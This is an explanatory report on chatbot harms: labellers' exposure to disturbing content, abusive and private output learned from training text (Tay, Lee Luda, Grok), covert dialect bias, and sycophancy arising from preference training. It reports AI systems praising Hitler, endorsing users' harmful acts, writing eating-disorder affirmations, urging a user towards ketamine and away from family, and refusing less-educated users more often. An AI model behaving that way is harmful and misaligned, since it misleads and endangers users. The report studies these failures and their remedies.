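Suppose a company wants labels for 10,000 conversations, a fifth of them disturbing, and asks five people to label each one. Labellers would view the 2,000 disturbing conversations a total of 10,000 times. If a model labels 80% of the conversations instead, the reduction in labellers' exposure depends on which conversations it labels. The table assumes two minutes per view and pay of $15 an hour.

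| | Human views | Disturbing views | Disturbing share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| Model takes 80% of each kind | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | $5,000 |
| Model takes only the 8,000 harmless conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | $5,000 |

Automating evenly removes 8,000 disturbing views. But companies have reason to give the model the easy cases and leave people the ones that are difficult for it, so the remaining 2,000 views may be the hardest to judge. In the extreme case (last row), automation removes no disturbing views, only the harmless work between them.

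Automation may not reduce each labeller's exposure if the company also cuts staff. If 50 people shared the original work, each had 200 disturbing views. If the company automates evenly and keeps only ten of them, total exposure falls by 80%, but each remaining labeller still has 200 disturbing views. A company that reports how much it has automated should therefore also report how much disturbing material each remaining worker sees.

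Wages fall by $20,000 in either case. Workers who lose this income don't benefit from a safer process unless they find other work, which may be hard for those who cannot take a conventional job. Their loss is better addressed by paying the remaining workers more and helping the others find work than by having people read descriptions of abuse that a model could label just as well.

It is harder to tell whether a model labels them just as well, because some judgements of harm depend on who is reading. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to label ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Those who first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experience of the subject called 17.3% of the posts clearly harmful, against 9.5% in the comparison group, and agreed with one another less. The conversation may have led them to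 think the researchers wanted to hear about harm. The posts were also deliberately hard cases, so the effect on ordinary ones is probably smaller. Even so, the result suggests that a company would lose information if it replaced varied readers with a single model.

A model can also pass on its own bias. Park and colleagues cite research showing that commercial moderation systems often misclassify language about race and gender, and may flag a post that argues against hatred. A chatbot trained on such labels could learn to avoid these subjects altogether. Human labellers also make mistakes, but five people's mistakes partly differ, so a majority vote can correct some of them. A majority vote across five runs of one model helps much less.

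Companies can keep some human judgement with less harm to workers. For example, a model could label the clear cases, while a varied group of people who volunteer for the work, and are paid well for it, check the disputed cases and a small random sample. Companies could also limit how many cases each person sees. Nobody has shown how small the sample can be before important errors go unnoticed.

### Unions, associations and the law

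An individual labeller has little power to obtain such terms. In June 2025 the Global Trade Union Alliance for Content Moderators published eight protocols for the industry. Perrigo reports that they call for:

- limits on daily exposure to traumatic content
- an end to unrealistic quotas and productivity targets
- mental health support at any hour, for at least two years after a worker leaves
- mental health training for workers and supervisors
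- living wages
- workplace democracy
- protections for migrant workers
- the right to form or join a union

The unions wrote the protocols for content moderators, but most of them would suit labellers just as well. The demand for support after the job ends is especially relevant to people on short contracts. When the protocols came out, it was unclear whether any technology company would adopt them. Telus said it believed it already complied with all eight, but Tunc, who earned a little over $4 an hour, said asking her employer for a decent salary would change nothing. A company's claim that it complies is hard to check without an outside inspector.

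Labellers have also begun to organise themselves, for example through the Data Labelers Association in Kenya. One obstacle is that companies can move the work elsewhere. After a TIME investigation of a Facebook moderation site in Kenya led to two lawsuits, Facebook's owner, Meta, switched to a contractor in Ghana, where pay and conditions are reportedly worse.

Meta agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators, but the settlement does not bind other companies. In many countries, general workplace safety law covers psychological as well as physical risks, but it mainly protects employees, and platforms often treat labellers as independent contractors.

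The European Union's Platform Work Directive addresses part of this gap. Member states were given until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers online work as well as jobs such as delivery, and makes it easier for workers to prove that they are employees. Platforms must assess the risks that their automated management systems pose to employees' mental health, and a human must make any decision to suspend an account. The directive doesn't limit how much disturbing material workers may be shown. It also applies only to work done inside the EU, so it doesn't protect a labeller in Nairobi who reads such material for a European company.

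## Abusive text, stereotypes and private data learned from training text

Much of the abuse that labellers read is text that a chatbot might otherwise repeat. When a model learns to predict text, its score depends on the probability it gave to the word that came next, regardless of whether the sentence was cruel, false or private.

A model can also exaggerate what it has learned. Suppose 60% of the sentences about a nurse in the training text call the nurse "she". A model that has learned this accurately will give "she" a probability of 60%, but a chatbot that always picks the most likely word will write "she" every time.

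In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) measured how closely a chatbot's rate of offensive replies matches that of its training text. An automatic classifier flagged as offensive 16.5% of people's replies in a sample of Reddit discussions and 19.3% of the replies from a model trained on Reddit. When the same model took part in polite small talk, the classifier flagged 8.1% of its replies, about twice people's rate in such conversations. Further training on friendlier conversations reduced the model's rate to 1.8%.

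### Tay and Lee Luda

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017), Tay imitated the style of a 19-year-old woman and used people's responses to refine its conversational model. Hostile users could therefore supply the material it learned from. Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day because of its racist and sexist tweets, and its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for them (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016).

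Microsoft had reason to expect abuse. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with a chatbot as with another person. Other research they cite suggests that one in ten conversations with a chatbot may include unprovoked abuse from the user. A chatbot that learns directly from its users may therefore take in more hostility than it would from ordinary human conversation. A developer can reduce this risk by collecting the conversations and checking them before training.

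The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda gave offensive replies and breached people's privacy. Its developer, Scatter Lab, gave it the character of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. In January 2021 people complained that it made racist and homophobic remarks and insulted disabled people. The Korea Times (2021) reported that it also gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

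Scatter Lab had taken the text from its other apps, including one that gave dating advice to people who submitted their chats from KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company trained its model on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It also built a database of 100 million messages by women in their twenties, from which Luda picked its replies. A reply could therefore be a real woman's private message, even if the model had memorised nothing. The other people in the submitted chats may never have used the dating-advice app.

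In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or about 15 US cents for each of the 600,000 users. The apps' login terms mentioned "New Service Development", but the regulator ruled that this was not explicit consent.

In June 2025, a Seoul court awarded users who sued Scatter Lab up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected the company's claims that it had disguised people's identities well enough and that training a chatbot was exempt as scientific research. Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

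### Grok's changed instructions

A company can also cause a model to give abusive replies without training it on new text. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also claimed that people with surnames like Steinberg kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Because the posts were public, they could hurt Jewish people who had never used Grok.

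Over the preceding weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its replies. The line told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it on the day of the posts, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI blamed other lines in Grok's instructions. In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company says that an update on the night of 7 July brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. Its engineers experimented with the instructions and traced the problem to lines that told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of a post, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. In a thread that already contained hate speech, these instructions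 led Grok to add more.

The most likely explanation is that training had left Grok able to write such posts, and that the new instructions made it much more likely to do so. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. Musk also pointed to the training. He wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports.

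Companies should therefore test a changed instruction as carefully as a new model. xAI had a warning less than two months before the Hitler posts. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to stop employees from changing it without review.

### Covert bias

Leading chatbots now rarely produce openly abusive text in ordinary use, which is partly why Grok's posts made the news. Bias without insults is harder to notice because each reply can look reasonable on its own.

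The best-known test is in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which examined 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for prejudice against speakers of African American English. Without mentioning race, the researchers put tweets in African American English into sentences such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model considered each adjective on a list. They then did the same with tweets in standard American English. If "lazy" was more probable after "I be so happy" than after "I am so happy", the model associated laziness with the dialect.

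The researchers paired 2,019 tweets with standard English translations, so that only the dialect differed. They also compared unrelated tweets in each dialect, because in real life people's topics differ as well as their grammar. The results were similar. To measure open stereotypes, they asked the models directly about African Americans.

An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five adjectives that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 associated most strongly with each. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, but not GPT-3, on human feedback.

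| | Asked about African Americans | Shown African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

Hofmann and colleagues scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). GPT-3.5's open stereotypes scored 1.05, far more favourable than GPT-3's. Its covert stereotypes scored −1.03, not significantly different from GPT-3's −1.15. So human feedback apparently widened the gap between open and covert stereotypes by improving the open answers, while the prejudice against the dialect stayed about the same. Larger models also had weaker open stereotypes but stronger covert ones.

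The researchers then had the models judge imaginary defendants with a tweet as the only evidence. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants described as murderers, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. The models also matched speakers of the dialect less often with jobs such as professor or psychologist, and more often with ones such as cook or guard.

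Only the difference in conviction rates between the dialects is informative, because a tweet alone could not justify convicting six defendants in ten. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing did not explain the results. However, the study measured the probabilities of single words, and a chatbot might refuse to answer such questions in a real conversation. The models also date from 2023 or earlier.

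In 2025 Minh Duc Bui and colleagues, including Hofmann, ran similar tests on newer models with German dialects. Every model associated dialect speakers with more negative traits. Unlike in the American study, the bias was stronger when the researchers told the models outright that someone spoke a dialect. This may be because developers had trained the models to speak well of African Americans but not of rural Germans.

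Some users also get worse service. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short descriptions of a user in front of factual questions. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused nearly 11% of the questions when the user was described as less educated and not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. Anthropic has since replaced that model, so the figures are evidence that this can happen, but weaker evidence of how often it happens now.

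### Memorised text and stored chats

A language model can reproduce parts of its training text even without a database like Luda's. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and selected 1,800 samples that looked memorised. They checked these against the training data and confirmed that 604 were, including some with people's names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers had picked out suspicious samples, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary replies contain copied text. But some of the passages had appeared in only one training document, so even a private detail that isn't widespread can be at risk.

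Companies usually store users' chatbot conversations and may later train models on them. Employees or hackers may also be able to read the stored conversations. Users can also publish more than they intend. Forbes reported in August 2025 that search engines could find more than 370,000 Grok conversations after users pressed a "share" button, which created a web page for each one.

These users needed a clear warning and pages that search engines could not list. Measures against memorisation would not have protected them, because the full conversations were public. For training, the most direct protection is to ask users first and explain what will happen to their messages. Deleting a stored chat later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

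### Cleaning the training text

Developers can remove abusive text before training. Xu and colleagues tried this in two ways, using a classifier to find offensive Reddit posts. When they removed the flagged exchanges, they kept about 70% of the text, and the share of the model's replies that a classifier flagged as offensive fell from 15.9% to 5.8%. When they removed everything by users who were often offensive, they kept only 30% of the text, and the share fell only to 11.1%. The second method left in offensive posts by the many people who are only occasionally offensive.

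A model that has seen little abuse may also respond badly to it. Xu and colleagues note that their chatbots often copied the user's words, so a chatbot trained on clean text might repeat an insult. Dinan and colleagues add that in the filtering experiment mentioned earlier, some replies to abusive users seemed flirtatious and others were aggressive.

Filters also wrongly flag some groups' speech as offensive. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that widely used hate-speech datasets link features of African American English with toxicity. A developer who cleans training text with a classifier built on such data may throw out harmless writing by Black authors, leaving the model fewer examples of how they ordinarily write.

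*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared how group members and outsiders judged 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. Members and outsiders disagreed about toxicity on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, but with posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw.

Existing tools matched the group members' judgement 63.6% of the time on average. That is barely better than flagging nothing, which would have been right about 60% of the time because only about 40% of the posts were toxic. The tools probably do better on ordinary text, since a model generated these posts and people often disagreed about them, even within a group. Training a classifier on the group members' labels improved accuracy by 5.5% over the best existing tool.

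Removing duplicates from the training text is especially useful for protecting private data. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training text about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that appeared once. Deleting nine of the ten copies could therefore prevent nearly all of the model's reproductions of that passage. Removing duplicates doesn't protect a phone number that appears only once, so developers have to find and remove it.

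Removing some identifying details may not be enough. Scatter Lab also posted its models on the code-sharing site GitHub, with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. Future of Privacy Forum reports that the messages revealed 22 first names and 34 locations without the neighbourhood, along with people's gender and relationships. The regulator still found a violation, because someone could use such details to identify a person. Software can recognise a phone number by its format, but detecting that a first name, a town and a recent break-up together identify one person is much harder.

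### Safety training and replacement replies

Developers can also teach a model how to respond to abuse. When a classifier flagged a message or its reply in the training conversations, Xu and colleagues replaced the reply with a change of subject. They compared this method with leaving the model unchanged and with adding a safety classifier that triggered a change of subject.

The test used 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot. Three people judged each new reply.

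| Protection | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Safe replies added to the training | 75.6% |
| Classifier trained on existing examples of abuse | 87.2% |
| Classifier also trained on attempts to provoke chatbots | 94.4% |
| The same classifier, plus one for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

Blocking listed words did little to prevent offensive replies, because the chatbot could still form offensive sentences from permitted words. In a separate automatic test, blocking one list reduced the share of replies flagged from 10.0% to 9.1%, and blocking another reduced it to 7.9%.

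The best single classifier changed the subject in only 0.3% of the chatbot's replies in normal conversation, and people enjoyed talking to the protected chatbot about as much as to the original. Adding the classifier for topics such as politics and medicine increased the share of acceptable replies by 2.2 percentage points, but the chatbot then changed the subject in 4.8% of its replies in normal conversation, 16 times as often.

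The test favoured the best classifier because its training examples came from the same kind of conversation as the test. The conversations were also fixed in advance. Real users would see which messages the classifier caught and try others, so 94.4% probably overstates how well it would work on a chatbot under attack.

Safe replies can still be poor ones. When one user wrote that they made fun of old people, the system proposed talking about the musician Gary Numan. This is better than agreeing, as the unprotected chatbot did, but it leaves the remark unchallenged. In another example, the safe reply to "I hate everyone" was an offer to talk about a chain of party shops. Such a reply could harm somebody in distress, who needs a system that recognises a crisis.

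Today's models can handle such remarks much better because preference training, such as Constitutional AI, teaches them to disagree with a hateful remark or decline a request in words that fit the conversation. A safety classifier is still useful as a second barrier because it can work even when a bad instruction has undermined the model's training. During the Grok incident, xAI said it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X.

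However, a classifier that checks one reply at a time will miss most covert bias, because a suggestion that someone look for work as a cook seems harmless on its own. The bias appears only when a developer sends the same request in two dialects, or under different names, and compares the answers over many trials. Hofmann and colleagues note that common datasets for human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Developers could add pairs of such requests to the training data and hold others back to test whether the difference has shrunk.

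## Why chatbots agree too readily, and what that does to users

Preference training makes chatbots better at objecting to abuse, but it can also teach them sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of whether they are right. A sycophantic chatbot may drop a correct answer because the user asks "Are you sure?", or tell someone who has treated a friend badly that they have nothing to apologise for.

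### From ratings to agreement

To train a reward model, developers need a formula that links labellers' choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same message, P is the probability that a rater prefers a, and r(a) and r(b) are the answers' scores, or rewards. The sigmoid function turns any number t into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)), where e is about 2.718. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as r(a) rises further above r(b).

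Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the chatbot can either agree or correct it. If raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, the gap between the rewards is the natural logarithm (ln) of the odds:

r(agree) − r(correct) = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Developers then train the chatbot to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best compromise is:

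π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

In this formula, x is the user's message and y is a possible answer. The original model gives that answer with probability π₀(y | x), and the trained model gives it with probability π(y | x). The answer's reward is r(x, y), and exp(t) means e to the power t. The strength of the penalty is β (beta), so a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

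Because Z(x) is the same for both answers, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.20 ÷ β). With β = 0.1, that is about 7.4. If the original model agreed half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1, and the trained model agrees about 88% of the time.

| β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Agreement after training, from 50% | Agreement after training, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 6% |
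| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 74% |

If β = 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training brings it to the raters' 55%. A smaller β amplifies the raters' slight preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

The 88% illustrates how a small bias can grow, but it is not a forecast for any product. The example leaves out the countless other answers a real chatbot can give, and the differences in accuracy and clarity that raters also care about. The formula also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly and that training reaches the theoretical optimum.

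Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the same formula, though their β is the reciprocal of the one used here. They then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers received a higher average reward.

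On those questions, a chatbot wrote several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The more answers it wrote, the more often it agreed with the user. On questions where answers that corrected the user earned more reward, the same procedure made the chatbot agree less often. Training on preferences can therefore also reduce sycophancy, if accurate answers earn more reward.

### How much raters favour agreement

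Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 88.7% agreed that preference training was the primary cause of sycophancy.

The ratings only partly support this view. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human ratings. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. But this preference was often strongest when the user was right, and a model should learn to agree in those cases.

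The preference also varied with the raters and their task. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Raters in Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in five countries to study diverse values, preferred the less agreeable answer 2.3 points more often.

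Replacing human raters with a model may not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". For each value, the researchers then trained one copy of a small model on instructions that emphasised it and another on instructions that emphasised its opposite. On average, the first group of models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the second. The difference is modest, and the researchers chose the 20 values because they were likely to produce one.

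Shapira and colleagues suspect that people favour agreement most when they rate answers to their own messages, because they may reward an answer that shares their misconception. The researchers did not test this idea, but OpenAI had used ratings of that kind in a ChatGPT update a year earlier.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

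The updated GPT‑4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

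OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction. The user trial was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied on user approval, which had probably helped to cause the problem.

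By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. This written rule did little good without a test that could stop the release.

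### Advice about personal conflicts

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case, but ordinary chatbots also tend to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They measured the share of replies that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do, counting only replies that took a clear position.

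Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They used three sets of messages:

- **Requests for advice (3,027):** People endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. The models' rate was 48% higher, and the labels on the researchers' chart suggest that this means percentage points, or a rate of about 87%.
- **Conflicts posted on Reddit (2,000):** Readers of the forum r/AmITheAsshole had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.
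- **Statements about harmful acts (6,560):** These included lying about having sent documents and copying a supervisor's signature onto work. The models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

The advice questions give the most informative comparison with people. For the Reddit posts, the human rate was 0% by design, because the researchers chose only posts where readers had condemned the writer. A model answering at random would have endorsed about half of them. For the harmful acts, the typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. It endorsed 47% of those, or roughly one in ten of all the acts, which is still a lot for forgery and deception.

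Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit, and were randomly assigned to read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to take their side or not.

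Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table compares those who received the sycophantic replies with the others.

| | Imagined conflict, replies in different tones (804 people) | Imagined conflict, replies labelled human or AI (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
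|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but these results are the closest to ordinary use. In their messages to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

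These effects did not change significantly with a warm or machine-like tone, or when people were told that a human had written the reply. Labelling replies "written by AI" may therefore do little to protect users. People who considered the adviser objective were more strongly affected, and participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "fair" or "honest".

Participants also rated the replies of the chatbot that took their side 9–15% higher in quality, and they trusted that chatbot more. In two of the experiments, they were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A company that trains its chatbot on users' immediate approval, or judges it by how often they come back, therefore has a reason to let it keep taking their side.

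The experiments did not include a neutral chatbot, so the gap may come partly from criticism making people feel guilty. People who feel more in the right are also not always mistaken. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, no one knew who had really been at fault in the live chats, and the researchers had steered people towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. The study also measured people's intentions after one session, not whether they later made up.

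Newer models have the same tendency. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a July 2026 paper, found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o were sycophantic on average across 30 decision tasks. It found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy over time.

### What counts as sycophancy

In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% of experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviour the word covers. They rated 24 descriptions from −3 (not at all sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). They gave the highest rating to abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but showing deference through tone or by avoiding criticism averaged 0.21.

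Which chatbots look safe depends on how sycophancy is measured. Ye and colleagues report that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which checks whether a model gives way when the user disputes a fact. It was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and indirectness in personal advice. A company could truthfully report progress on one kind of sycophancy while users still encountered the other.

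*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy broadly, as excessive protection of the user's desired self-image. This definition covers flattery that contains no false statement, but it can also count appropriate support as a fault. *FIGS* (2026) criticises *ELEPHANT* for including acknowledgement of feelings in its sycophancy score, because a chatbot can then be marked down for warmth that the situation calls for.

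*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines warmth, politeness and genuine agreement as sycophantic only when they replace independent judgement or a needed correction. Suppose a user writes that her sister must hate her because she hasn't answered a message. A chatbot can say that the silence must hurt without agreeing that the sister hates her. But if the user has described years of cruelty, agreeing that she was treated badly may be accurate.

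The timing of agreement also matters. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), experts compared chatbots' replies with clinical practice. One stressed that validation can be necessary, while others said that constant agreement "doesn't challenge thinking". Several thought a chatbot could begin by affirming the person, as long as it later introduced some challenge. Scoring only the first reply can't show whether a chatbot does this.

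### Changing the ratings and the training

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest reducing sycophancy by recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing their ratings, so that agreement earns less reward when users need correcting. The differences between their three collections make this plausible, but the researchers did not train a chatbot on rebalanced ratings.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the worked example above, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the gap and keep agreement at 50%. They derived the penalty mathematically and did not test it, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs software that can recognise agreement during training, which is hard when a chatbot agrees through selective framing.

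Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. When users pushed back against Claude, the rate was 18%, twice as high as when they didn't. Anthropic has tried training on examples of disagreement.

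The company then invented conversations about relationships in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The researchers tested the resulting models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

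The result is encouraging because the test used real conversations and made it hard for the model to change course. But Anthropic changed other things between the two versions and says it cannot tell how much the new examples contributed. Claude also did the grading, so the result may partly reflect Claude's own criteria for a good reply.

### Changing the instructions and the user profile

Developers can change a chatbot's instructions faster than they can retrain it. OpenAI says a new system prompt reduced much of the harm from its GPT-4o update before it withdrew the update, but it gave no measurements. Small changes in wording can have large effects. In an experiment in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model showed sycophantic agreement 93% of the time with a casually worded prompt, 5% with a neutral one and 2% with one framed for an expert. A remedy that works only with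 certain wording is unreliable, because users choose their own words.

Companies can also limit the information a chatbot receives about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's question. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The researchers suggest leaving out or rewriting profiles when a question calls for correction, though a chatbot may give worse advice without details of the user's circumstances.

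### Rewarding longer-term benefit

Cheng and colleagues want developers to reward long-term benefit as well as immediate satisfaction. If a user sought advice about a quarrel, for example, the company might ask a month later whether the advice had helped. This would address the cause more directly than giving the chatbot a new instruction, but they report no trial of it. Such feedback would arrive slowly, many users would never give it, and a friendship might recover or fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The company would also have to keep track of users' private conflicts.

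### The risk of a contrary chatbot

A chatbot that corrects people too readily can also do harm. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. They found complaints that ChatGPT validated users excessively, and also that it blamed them for its own mistakes. One user reported that it kept sending links to a mental health crisis line while they were trying to correct it. These accounts do not show how common the problem is.

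Attempts to make a chatbot less sycophantic can also make it agree less when the user is right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* reports that adjusting a model's internal activity to reduce sycophancy also lowered its agreement with correct statements by 30% when the prompt was neutral.

Making chatbots colder could deprive users of comfort without protecting them from bad advice. In the experiments on personal conflicts, endorsement in a machine-like tone affected people's judgement about as much as endorsement in a warm one. The case for colder chatbots comes from research, cited by Ye and colleagues, in which training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users expressed vulnerability.

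Developers need to test whether chatbots disagree too readily as well as whether they agree too readily. If every user in a test is wrong, a chatbot that disagrees with everyone gets a perfect score. A better test would use two versions of the same story, one in which the user owes an apology and one in which they don't, and check that the chatbot's advice changes with the facts.

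## How long conversations can strengthen delusions

A single sycophantic reply can leave someone too sure that they were right in a quarrel, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing for weeks may help its user form a far stranger belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was living in a false universe and had to unplug his mind from it. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine, which can itself distort perception, and to cut ties with his family.

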